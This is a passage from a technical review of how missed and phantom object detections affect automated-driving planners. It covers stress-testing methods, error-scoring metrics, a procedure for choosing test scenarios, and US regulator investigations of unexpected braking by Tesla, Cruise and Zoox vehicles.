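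This result does not apply to a stopped car, for which two seconds can already be too long, as the earlier calculation showed. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) calculates a limit for a stopped car ahead from physics instead of searching for one. Its tracker loses the car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A stationary vehicle in the self-driving car's lane would have tested the car-following planner more severely than any case in the table.

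### Likely errors that seldom cause a crash

Sadeghi and colleagues used their error model to check how plausible the crash-causing records were. The model assigned these records a higher likelihood than 95 to 99 percent of BEVFusion's real output on held-out drives.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because a crashing record's high likelihood may come more from its clean frames than from its harmful ones. A real record has small position errors throughout, while a crashing record is perfect except where the search has changed it, and the error model seems to give perfect positions a higher likelihood. When the researchers searched for the most likely crashing records, the mean position error fell to 0.01 metres or less in every scenario. The number of missed frames rose to between 40 and 145, compared with 1 to 63 in the records refined for NDS-t.

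They also made random changes to the records that caused crashes, switching some detections on or off and adding position noise. The share of records that still caused a crash fell quickly as the changes grew, while the detector scores fell more slowly. So each record that causes a crash has many slight variants that don't, with similar detector scores.

The tracker explains part of this. It accepts an object after a single detection, so restoring one frame can be enough to make the object visible to the planner again. If each missed frame has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a detection, a 60-frame gap stays unbroken less than 5 per cent of the time. When a truck blocks the view, detections don't return at random for single frames. The test shows that the crashes are fragile when frames change independently, but in real long-lasting errors they often don't change independently.

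Whether such isolated failures matter also depends on whether errors persist from frame to frame. A pattern that would almost never arise from independent errors can be common if errors persist, and an error model that treats each frame separately can't represent that difference.

Sadeghi and colleagues accept that the likelihood of one record is not the probability of a crash, which is the sum of the probabilities of all records that end in a crash. Nobody can compute that sum, so nobody can show whether the danger exceeds a given safety limit. They compare their method to *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program unusual inputs to expose faults. A rare failure is still useful for that purpose because it can reveal a weakness in the planner that an engineer can fix.

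Hanselmann and colleagues object that earlier searches of this kind used simple synthetic scenes and cruder error models than theirs. Sadeghi and colleagues anticipate the point about error models, arguing that a wrong error model would also undermine any crash rate estimated by random sampling, whereas their search at least finds the failure without relying on its estimated probability.

Missed detections may not cause many crashes in learned planners. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined collisions of DiffusionDrive, a learned end-to-end model, in closed loop on the NeuroNCAP benchmark without inserted errors. The model had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of the runs that ended in a collision, and another model, SparseDrive, had done so in 95.8 per cent. The paper concludes that planning is the bottleneck, which agrees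 with what Ljungbergh and colleagues found for UniAD and VAD.

But the paper counts a vehicle as detected if the model reports it at least half the time while it is 5 to 35 metres away. A vehicle could be missing from the model's output for two seconds of a four-second approach and still meet that standard. So although the result is good evidence that these planners often hit vehicles they have detected, it does little to show that dropouts are harmless.

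### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

Sadeghi and colleagues look for one harmful record without estimating its probability, which Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) try to do in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*. They explain that plain simulation would take too many runs. If a detector has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing an obstacle in each frame, processes 20 frames a second and must miss the obstacle for a full second to cause a crash, a tester would need about 10⁴⁰ simulations to expect one crash.

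*Importance sampling* makes failures common by simulating a detector that misses objects far more often than the real one, then corrects for this by weighting each run. The weight is the run's probability under the real detector divided by its probability under the simulated one. If the real miss rate is 1 per cent and the simulated rate is 50 per cent, each missed frame multiplies the weight by 0.02 and each detected frame by 1.98. To estimate the true crash probability, the tester averages the weights over all runs, counting runs without a crash as zero.

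The hard part is choosing when the simulated detector should fail. Innes and Ramamoorthy used a small neural network to make this choice based on the distance to the car ahead. In each round, they ran 100 simulations, selected the few that came closest to a crash, and trained the network to make similar runs more likely. After ten rounds, they used 100 final runs for the estimate.

The test ran closed-loop in CARLA. The ego vehicle followed another car at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, until that car braked abruptly. A rule-based controller applied the emergency brakes if perception reported an obstacle within 10 metres, and a gap of less than 2 metres counted as a crash. An error model trained on 37,498 labelled objects imitated the YOLO camera detector. It could generate missed detections but not phantom objects.

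| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| Missing half of all frames at random | 77 in 100 runs | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Learned sampling | 52 in 100 runs | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Missing half the frames produced the most crashes, but those crashes were so improbable under the real detector that they were useless for the estimate. The learned sampler was not given the dangerous distances, but it kept the detection rate near the detector's normal 98 to 99.9 per cent while the cars were far apart and lowered it only as they came close enough for a failure to brake to cause a crash.

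The estimate has a standard error of about three quarters of its own size, so it gives at best an order of magnitude. More seriously, the error model samples each frame independently, given the object's type, position, heading and degree of occlusion. A probability near 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is roughly that of seven independent misses in a row at a miss rate of 1 per cent. If each miss had a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame, as in the earlier example, the probability would be about 1 in 190. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road, conditions that could make a detector miss the same car for a whole approach.

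Long sequences of errors also make the sampling unreliable, because the weights multiply at every frame and a handful of runs can dominate the average. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) therefore switched to *adaptive multilevel splitting* in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*. This method starts with ordinary simulations and measures how close each one comes to breaking a safety rule. It discards the safest runs, copies the others up to the point where they became dangerous, and simulates them again from there with new random errors. It repeats these steps until some runs break the rule.

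The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that pass each stage. If a tenth of the runs pass each of four stages, and passing the last one means a failure, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Unlike adaptive importance sampling, the method is guaranteed to converge to the true probability as the number of runs grows, though only for the error model in use. In a simulated highway lane change, again with a controller that was not learned, it gave better estimates than plain simulation and importance sampling with fewer runs.

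### Agents rewarded for making perception fail

Reinforcement learning can also search for the most likely way for a system to fail. In adaptive stress testing, an agent learns to disturb a simulation until the system being tested fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent gets the highest total reward by finding the most probable sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.

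In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to lidar perception. In one recorded scene, their search removed 15 laser points from a turning vehicle at a single time step. The detector then reported the vehicle's heading almost backwards, and the system predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. A simpler attack that handled each frame separately removed 112 points and made the detector miss the vehicle throughout.

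They then simulated rain in 123 recorded scenes. In heavy rain, the search made the tracker lose a vehicle or misplace it by more than 2 metres in 51.2 per cent of scenes, compared with 25.1 per cent for random search. In another scene, light disturbances made a car in the next lane appear to be turning into the ego lane, which could cause needless hard braking. The tests did not include a planner, so they don't show how a car would respond to these errors. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) did include a learned controller, and used an agent to disturb the images it received.

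*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest result for learned driving policies. It trained four policies by reinforcement learning to turn left across traffic in closed loop. Each policy received its own car's speed and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. An adversary, also trained by reinforcement learning, chose when to disturb this input and which action to provoke, and was rewarded only for collisions. If it had instead been rewarded for lowering the driving policy's reward, it might have learned only to slow the car down.

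Without disturbances, the four policies crashed in 0 to 20 per cent of test runs. With the adversary, they crashed in 88 to 98 per cent, even though it disturbed an average of only 2 to 3.5 steps in runs of at most 30 steps. Random disturbances at 22 to 26 steps caused fewer crashes, between 38 and 76 per cent. Timing therefore mattered more than the number of errors, as in the left turn studied by Sadeghi and colleagues. But the adversary altered numbers in the input and never removed a vehicle, and its alterations were not based on the errors of a real detector.

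*Learning to identify safety-critical scenarios for an autonomous vehicle* (Fu, Pendleton and colleagues, 2022), a patent held by the self-driving company Motional, comes closer to a learned agent that produces missed detections. It describes a neural network that controls another road user, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The network can also make the ego vehicle's perception miss the pedestrian, misclassify them or put them in the wrong place. Its reward rises as the pedestrian gets closer to the car and falls each time the network uses another perception error, which should teach it to save the errors for when they are most dangerous. The patent reports no experiments.

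Developers can use such agents for training as well as testing. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) trains merging policies alongside an agent that distorts their observations, because a policy trained on random faults mostly learns to handle minor ones.

An agent that controls both a pedestrian's movements and the car's perception may find collisions that no driver could avoid. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden make a similar criticism of adaptive stress testing in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, and their own agent does not alter the car's perception. It drives the car ahead, within limits on speed and braking, and tries to make a learned policy run into it. Neither of the two policies they tested had crashed in ten hours of hand-designed tests, but against this agent the one trained by imitation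 crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning crashed 16 times.

The imitation-trained policy targeted a two-second gap to the car ahead. When the gap was longer, the policy kept accelerating, even if the car ahead was braking hard. Kuutti and colleagues did not test dropouts, but this flaw would probably make a dropout more dangerous. If the car ahead disappeared from the input and reappeared more than two seconds away, the policy would keep accelerating towards it.

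## Choosing test scenarios from recorded drives

Recorded drives contain errors that a real detector made, so the errors are known to be plausible, but there are a great many of them. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) counted 3,865 cars that BEVFusion missed in at least one labelled frame of the nuScenes validation drives, which total about 50 minutes. At that rate, a thousand hours of city driving would contain more than four million missed cars, most of them irrelevant to the ego vehicle's plan.

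### Finding the errors

Phantoms are easier to find than misses. Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues note in *Failing to Learn* (2017) that test drivers notice phantoms because the car stops or swerves for nothing. A missed object can pass unnoticed, especially if it is beside the road or the car was slowing down anyway. People can find misses by drawing boxes around the real objects in every frame, but this is too expensive for thousands of hours of recordings.

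Ramanagopal and colleagues looked for missed detections without labels, using two kinds of inconsistency. The first is between frames: if a tracker is still following a car's patch of the image where the detector reports nothing, the detector may have missed that car. The second is between two cameras mounted side by side. A car detected in the right-hand image should appear at a predictable place in the left-hand one, so a detection in only one image also suggests a miss. Many of these suspected misses are false alarms, for instance because the tracker has drifted, so a small trained classifier uses the position, size and overlap of the boxes to separate them from real misses.

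The system was trained on images from a game engine and tested on real drives with three detectors. Average precision for the flagged misses was 0.87 to 0.94 with the tracker and 0.77 to 0.88 with the paired cameras. The two methods mostly found different misses. For the most accurate detector, they flagged 1,335 and 1,509, with 493 in common. In Oxford, several junctions had about twice the error rate of similar junctions on the same route, which is consistent with a detector repeating its mistakes when the view is the same. The method involves no planner and flags single frames, so a developer would have to join neighbouring frames to find a long dropout.

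The main difficulty in finding missed detections is that a tracker can't fill in an object the detector has never reported. With a recording, a developer can find some of these misses by running the tracker backwards in time from a later detection. If the detector first reports a parked car at 20 metres, the car was also there when it was 60 metres away. If a person was driving, hard braking when the detector reported nothing ahead can also suggest a missed object. Neither clue proves a miss, so someone still has to look at the recording.

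### Scoring an error by how much it changes the plan

To decide which errors matter, a developer can run a planner on the true objects and on the reported ones and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, do this with a learned planner that outputs probabilities instead of a single path. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it gives the probability that the car will be in each 30-centimetre square of a grid. Their score, planning KL-divergence or PKL, is

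PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | o) ).

Here x is the car's future position, o* the true objects, o the reported objects and Δ the time ahead. D_KL(P ‖ Q) is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all positions, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the planner has only two options, driving on and stopping. If its probability of driving on is 90 per cent with the true objects and 80 per cent with the reported ones, the divergence is 0.04. If a phantom cuts the second probability to 10 per cent, the divergence is 1.76.

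When Philion and colleagues ranked the errors of MEGVII, a leading lidar detector at the time, the worst was a phantom directly in front of the car. It made the truck ahead appear to be moving backwards, and the planner predicted a stop. Most of the other high-ranking errors also included a phantom close to the car. The researchers then inserted phantoms at every point of a grid and found that the most harmful positions lay along the car's likely path. They asked online workers to compare pairs of error patterns on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79 per cent of 730 answers agreed with PKL about which was more dangerous. Comments from some workers suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

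*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the usual practice of averaging PKL over a dataset. To choose test cases, a developer would instead sort the scores of individual moments. These scores depend strongly on what the car is doing. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), the MEGVII detector's average PKL was 0.13 when the car was standing still and 1.35 when it was barely moving, although its average precision was almost the same. The planner in that paper also does not know the route, so it may not know which way to turn at a junction.

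Many planners output one fixed plan, so the divergence is infinite whenever the two plans differ. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) avoids this by spreading each planned position into a bell curve of width h. The divergence is then at most the squared distance between the plans divided by 2h², plus a constant. For these planners, the distance between the two plans is a reasonable substitute for the divergence.

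### Scoring an error by what it costs

A large change of plan can be harmless, such as a wide detour on an empty road, and a small one can end in a collision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* therefore scores how an error changes the value that the planner assigns to its options. Let a* be the best action given the true scene p, and let U_p(a) and U_q(a) be the expected value of action a given the true scene and the reported scene q. The score, called TIP, is

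TIP = min over a of { [U_q(a*) − U_q(a)] − [U_p(a*) − U_p(a)] }.

TIP measures how much a perception error reduces the best action's advantage over an alternative. In the paper's example, a car can drive past a cone with no penalty or brake hard for a penalty of 5, and hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10. With the cone in its true place at the side, driving on is better by 5. If perception puts the cone in front of the car, braking is better by 5, so the score is −10. If perception instead gives a 40 per cent chance that the cone is in the way, driving on is still better, but only by 1. The score is then −4 even though the plan doesn't change, so TIP can also detect errors that nearly change the planner's decision.

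The paper tested this on 1,000 five-second road scenes with a planner that weighs explicit, engineered costs. It scattered ghost vehicles at random over an area 70 metres long and 30 metres wide around the car, and separately deleted real vehicles at random. TIP, PKL, NDS and a distance-weighted score all got worse as the errors increased, so this test does little to show which of them best identifies dangerous errors. If the ghosts were spread evenly, about one in 17 would have been in a 3.5-metre-wide lane ahead of the car.

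A second, more informative test removed a stationary obstacle, at various distances, from the input of a car travelling at 14 m/s. The car could brake at no more than 4 m/s² and needed about 30 metres to stop. PKL rated the closest misses worst, but TIP rated the miss at 30 metres worst, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. TIP thus isolates the harm caused by the miss itself. The distinction matters less in a long dropout, because an obstacle missed at 20 metres was also missed a moment earlier at 30 metres.

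Ten drivers later compared scenes with real detector errors, in 258 pairs on which TIP and another score disagreed. They agreed with TIP in 61 per cent of comparisons with PKL and 82 per cent of those with NDS. For a learned planner without an explicit cost function, the paper replaces the value of each action with the probability that the planner gives it. That makes the score easy to compute, but an imitation policy's probabilities describe what drivers usually do, not how much worse a collision is than an unusual detour. All these tests were open-loop and scored single planning moments.

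Plan-based scores may not predict driving performance as well as their logic suggests. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors with PlanT, the learned planner that preceded PlanT 2.0, on 36 closed-loop routes in the CARLA simulator. The average distance between the plans made with true and detected objects had a correlation of 0.77 with the number of collisions, compared with 0.91 for the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). Average precision weighted towards nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955.

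The study did not test PKL or TIP, and its 16 detectors are a small sample for comparing correlations. It also averaged the plan differences over whole routes, so one dangerous second among thousands of harmless ones could barely change the average. The result is a good reason not to rank detectors by plan differences alone, but it is weaker evidence against using those differences to find individual errors.

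### Scoring an error by the braking it requires

Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake, without using the planner. They treat misses and phantoms separately because the same time to collision, say two seconds, means that the ego vehicle is in danger if it has missed a real car, but that it is about to brake unnecessarily if the object is a phantom.

For an object at distance R moving at constant speed u, an ego vehicle travelling at speed v with a reaction time of t must brake at

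a = (v − u)² / (2(R − (v − u)t)).

The score for a miss, *Maximum Deceleration Rate* (MDR), is the highest braking required in any frame of the miss, and its full version also accounts for the missed object's acceleration. The score for a phantom, *False Speed Reduction* (FSR), is the average braking required multiplied by the phantom's duration. A long-lasting phantom can therefore score higher than a brief one that requires harder braking. In one scene, a phantom that lasted 24 frames and required braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted three frames and required 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s.

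Kaul and colleagues tested three perception pipelines, without a planner, on the validation drives of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another set of labelled recordings. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below their chosen thresholds. In one case above the threshold, a phantom stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. It never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s. In a milder case, the detector missed a car in the ego lane for about 16 seconds. The MDR was only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop.

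Both scores need further checks before being used to select long-lasting errors. MDR ignores duration, so a single missed frame can score as high as a long dropout. FSR averages only the frames that require braking, but multiplies that average by the error's whole duration. A phantom that lasts 19 seconds but requires braking at 2 m/s² for only one of them would score 38 m/s. The highest recorded score was 200 m/s, more than any road car could lose, so FSR is better treated as a ranking than as a measure of actual speed lost.

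The check for whether the object was in the way mattered even more. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues ask whether the ego vehicle and the object could meet within five seconds if both accelerated or steered moderately. This check ignores lanes, and it kept 98 per cent of misses and 93 per cent of phantoms. About 90 per cent of the missed cars that then counted as critical in nuScenes were off the ego vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. A stricter check, which extends each vehicle's current motion along a single path, cut the critical misses in nuScenes from 2,946 to 47 and the critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99, but it may discard an object that would have turned into the path later.

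This affects one of the paper's main arguments for MDR. Among misses that required more than 3 m/s² of braking, 42 per cent never had a time to collision below two seconds, so a search based on that limit would overlook them. But many of these missed objects were probably never in the car's way. The stricter check raised MDR's rank correlation with a standard measure of required braking from 0.30 to 0.68. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to find candidate failures, not to certify safety.

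### A procedure for selecting test cases

A developer could combine these methods to find long-lasting errors in the ego lane, though none of these papers tested the combined procedure described below. Suppose the ego vehicle was travelling at 14 m/s when its detector lost a stopped car 45 metres ahead for 2.5 seconds.

1. Keep errors in the ego lane, using the lane on the map. The path that the recorded driver took is a poor guide, because the driver may have steered around the obstacle. The stopped car is in the lane, so the error stays on the list.
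2. Keep errors that outlast the tracker's memory. With a memory of one second, the stopped car is missing from the planner's input for 1.5 seconds. Check for a misplaced box as well, since under the two-metre matching rule that Kaul and colleagues use, a car reported 2.1 metres from its true position counts as missed.
3. Run the planner twice at each recorded moment, once with the recorded object list and once with only this error corrected. Here, one plan brakes at 2.2 m/s² and the other holds its speed, so after two seconds they differ by 4.4 m/s, well above the threshold that Lusvarghi and Gozalvez set for PlanT 2.0. Other planners need thresholds of their own.
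4. Check that the scene is survivable with perfect perception. Braking at 2.2 m/s² is enough to stop in time, so a collision is physically avoidable. The planner must then also stop in time in closed loop when it receives the true objects, over several runs if its output varies.
5. Add matched scenes without the error. One has the same stopped car, detected throughout, and another has a lane that really is empty. For a phantom, the matching scenes are the same road without it and the same road with a real stopped car in its place. A planner that brakes too readily will fail on the empty roads, and one that ignores obstacles will fail on the real cars.
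6. Run the original error in closed loop. After the first second, during which the tracker still reports the car, a planner that holds its speed must eventually brake at 4.9 m/s² to avoid a collision. One that accelerates at 1 m/s² must brake at 6.7 m/s², and will crash if the car is limited to 6 m/s².

The third step could discard a serious fault. If a planner ignores the stopped car even when it is in the object list, its plans with and without that entry are the same, and the dropout seems harmless. This might happen with UniAD, which drove into vehicles it had detected. A developer should therefore keep a separate list of cases in which the self-driving car must brake to avoid a collision and neither plan includes braking.

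In closed-loop replay, the ego vehicle no longer follows the recorded path, so the tester must also choose whether the dropout ends at the recorded time or at the recorded distance from the object. A planner that accelerates reaches that distance sooner, so an error tied to distance ends earlier and does less harm than one tied to time. If the cause of the detector's failure is unknown, it makes sense to test both.

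End-to-end models need new camera images whenever the car leaves its recorded path. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, reduce this work by rendering images in advance from positions the car might reach after four seconds. They score the plan made from the real images, then the plans made from the rendered ones, giving most weight to plans that start nearest to where the first would have ended. Across 83 planners, these scores explained 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary open-loop tests. The method needed about 13 planner runs per scene instead of 80. Their hard test set, navhard, contains 450 recorded moments and 5,462 rendered ones. The method could screen candidates with little computation, but it evaluates plans only at the start and four seconds later, so it could miss a two-second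 dropout that begins and ends between those times.

### Why the scene must be survivable

Without the survivability check, a tester could blame a perception error for a crash that would have happened anyway. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how often this might occur. They changed traffic scenes just enough to make the vehicle ahead brake hard, then tested two learned planners in closed loop. Both planners received the true positions of all vehicles, with no perception error inserted.

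In 64 hard scenes based on nuScenes, Flow Planner caused a collision or left the road 42 per cent of the time, and Diffusion Planner did so 11 per cent of the time. Every scene had passed a check that the ego vehicle could avoid a collision if it reacted 0.6 seconds after the braking became visible. About half the scenes required braking of at least 2 m/s², and the hardest required 4.0 m/s². In 82 hard scenes from CommonRoad, another collection of traffic scenes, Flow Planner failed 57 per cent of the time and Diffusion Planner 28 per cent.

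If a tester had added a dropout to the 64 scenes and tested only Flow Planner, roughly four in ten runs could have failed for reasons unrelated to the dropout. Checking only that a collision was physically avoidable would not have revealed this, because every scene passed that check. The tester also needs to confirm that the planner can drive each scene successfully with perfect perception.

The physical check may be too lenient, because the generator plans the ego vehicle's avoiding path using the other vehicle's future movements, which no driver could know. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested simply braking in the lane once the danger is visible. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenes from their main experiment, which were milder than the 64 hard ones, and never needed a deceleration above 2.0 m/s². For recorded drives, the human driver's success is some evidence that a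 scene is survivable, but the driver may have noticed the obstacle earlier or approached it more slowly.

Cao and colleagues use the human driver in a related way, ignoring any rule violation that the human also committed. This removes false alarms caused by wrong labels, such as a labelled object that the driver appears to drive through. They acknowledge that it can also hide real failures, because human driving is not always safe.

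It is better to run each scene many times with and without the perception error and report the difference in crash rates than to exclude every scene in which the planner ever fails with perfect perception. Exclusion would remove borderline cases, where a short dropout may be most likely to make a weak planner crash. If a planner crashes in one of ten runs with perfect perception and in six of ten with the dropout, the dropout accounts for about five of the six crashes.

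Matched scenes also show whether a planner has become safer only by driving more timidly. Zeng and colleagues retrained Diffusion Planner on their generated scenes, then repeated the training with examples that kept a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. The longer gap cut failures in critical scenes from 34.0 to 26.7 per cent. In the unedited versions of those scenes, the distance lost grew from about 1 to nearly 4 per cent of what the recorded driver covered. That may be a good trade, but a test set of only dangerous scenes would not have shown the loss.

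### Hard cases and the rate of failure

The failure rate on hand-picked hard cases does not measure how often a car will crash, because it depends on how the cases were selected as well as on the planner. Flow Planner failed in 42 per cent of 64 such cases, but in only 13 per cent of milder versions of the same cases. The planner was identical in both tests, and the only change was to one number that sets how hard the generated scenes must be.

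Researchers usually defend selected cases as a way to find faults, not to estimate risk, and Sadeghi and colleagues defend their search the same way. This defense is valid, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of two faults to fix first, and passing every selected case is not evidence that the car is safe.

Recordings do provide some information about frequency, because the developer knows how many hours were searched. If 20 errors from a thousand hours pass every step and the planner crashes on five of them, those errors would cause about five crashes per thousand hours under similar conditions. This estimate leaves out every dangerous error that the procedure missed or rejected. Checking a random sample of the rejects still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 300 sampled rejects cause no crash, the true crash rate among rejects could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean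 40,000 dangerous errors among four million rejects.

The choice of test cases can also bias comparisons between planners. Zeng and colleagues chose their critical test scenes partly because two planners had failed or nearly failed on them, and they acknowledge that this biased the test against one of the two, which they used as a baseline. The third step of the procedure above has a similar weakness, since it keeps errors that change one planner's plan. Another planner may look better on those cases only because it fails on different ones. A fair comparison would select cases with each planner in turn and test every planner on the combined set, or select cases by the braking required, which doesn't depend on any planner.

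## Missed and phantom objects on real roads

Recordings and simulations let researchers compare what a detector reported with what was there. After an incident on a public road, investigators may have only a driver's complaint, a video or the company's summary, so they often know what the car did but not what its detector reported. In the United States, two agencies publish most of the evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes but can only make recommendations.

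### Unexpected braking in Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Teslas, a possible effect of phantom objects. NHTSA's opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), lists 354 complaints about the Model 3 and Model Y from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers reported that their cars braked suddenly at highway speed while adaptive cruise control or another assistance feature was on, often several times in one trip. The investigation grew from an estimated 416,000 cars to 695,000 before NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026 (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2 July 2026).

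NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports that in the typical complaint the car lost 10 to 20 mph over 1 to 3 seconds. That ranges from gentle braking (10 mph over 3 seconds, or 1.5 m/s²) to emergency braking (20 mph in 1 second, or 8.9 m/s²). Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane.

NHTSA identified no crashes, which is plausible for speed losses of that size. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres. A car following one second behind at 70 mph starts with a gap of 31 metres. A tailgater could still hit the Tesla. Bloomberg News quoted a Wisconsin driver whose Model 3 braked sharply at about 60 mph. The driver said the pickup truck behind almost ran into it.

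That driver also reported a large truck coming the other way when the car braked. If the truck triggered the braking, the Tesla had detected a real object and misjudged its position or path, so this would not be a phantom object as defined here. In most complaints, drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, but the car may still have misjudged a vehicle in another lane.

Two patterns in the investigation are consistent with phantom objects but don't prove them. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows on the surface, and a detector could mistake a shadow for an obstacle. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data also matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which removed radar as a possible check on the cameras.

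The best evidence about the cause is not public. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), mentions 148 clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns" and asks how hard and how long the car braked in each. For the individual complaints and reports, it also asks which target the system had detected, which could distinguish a phantom from a real vehicle that the system had placed in the wrong lane. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asks NHTSA to keep the marked parts of Tesla's response secret permanently, and the closing document names no target or cause.

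A real object can also trigger false braking. In a separate 2021 recall (21V-846), Tesla traced false collision warnings and emergency braking to a communication fault between two computer chips, which could make the system assign the wrong speed to real vehicles. NHTSA treats emergency braking as distinct from the slowdowns in its investigation, so this fault does not explain them.

### What the fall in complaints shows

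Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the investigation. This decline is consistent with the updates having worked.

But complaints also depend on publicity. NHTSA notes that they rose around the time of the 2021 recall, the opening of the investigation and related news. NHTSA (2022) had 758 reports by 4 May 2022, when it sent Tesla its first request for information. That was more than twice as many as eleven weeks earlier, and both updates had come out by then. Some of the new reports probably described older incidents, but the rise shows that the number of complaints can increase while the number of faults falls.

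Complaints can also fall for reasons unrelated to the software, such as owners getting used to the braking, no longer using cruise control or selling the car. To measure the rate of unexpected braking, NHTSA would need to publish the distance driven with the system on and a consistent count of events. Even the starting figure is uncertain, because the document that opened the investigation lists 354 complaints, while the one that closed it gives the initial number as 314. Tesla's records contained 25,731 incidents, while NHTSA received 1,182 complaints.

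The fall is large enough that the cars probably improved, but it does not show whether Tesla removed phantom objects, corrected the positions of real ones or made the planner react less strongly. NHTSA closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low, and added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. It is unclear from the public documents whether the planner was learned or rule-based, and the investigation covered several systems and more than four years of software changes.

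### Rear-end crashes involving Cruise and Zoox

Hard braking led to crashes involving Cruise and Zoox robotaxis. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events by Cruise cars and ten crashes to which the cars contributed. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

NHTSA selected the 7,632 events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was justified. They include cases where the car was right to brake, so the total is not a count of phantoms.

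Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covers its entire US fleet of 1,194 cars, gives three possible causes of the unexpected braking. The system could wrongly predict the path of someone close behind, its sensors could become less precise because that person was close, or it could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Only the last cause could involve a phantom in the ego lane, but it could also involve a real object that posed no danger. Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to the defect but did not break them down by cause.

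Cruise disagreed with the regulator's conclusion and filed the recall to end the investigation. It had presented data in which unexpected braking was much less common for its cars than for human drivers. Even if that comparison is right, it doesn't show how many of the crashes were avoidable. The software updates changed perception, prediction and planning, so the later fall in hard braking doesn't show which of them was at fault.

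The same investigation covered Cruise cars that stopped and stayed where they were, which is one way a planner could respond to a persistent phantom. None of the cases NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or injury. The agency thought the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped and whether its hazard lights came on. It did not explain in its closing document why the cars stopped.

For Zoox, the causes are clearer. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the company's cars, all involving vulnerable road users and three causing injuries. Zoox describes the two crashes that led to the investigation:

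- In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, a Zoox car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake ran into the back of the car.
- In San Francisco four days later, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left to the right of the car's lane. The car wrongly expected a collision, braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit it.

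In both crashes the car reacted to a real person whose movements it had misjudged, so a detector with no phantoms would not have prevented either crash. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025, but told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after April 2024 and that it did not consider either one a safety defect.

These crashes still show what braking for a phantom object could cause, since the driver behind faces the same sudden braking whatever the reason for it. NHTSA opened the Tesla investigation because of complaints and the other two because of crash reports, so the incidents were selected differently and neither group shows how often unexpected braking causes a crash. Neither company disclosed in its filings whether its planner was learned.

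### The pedestrian in Tempe

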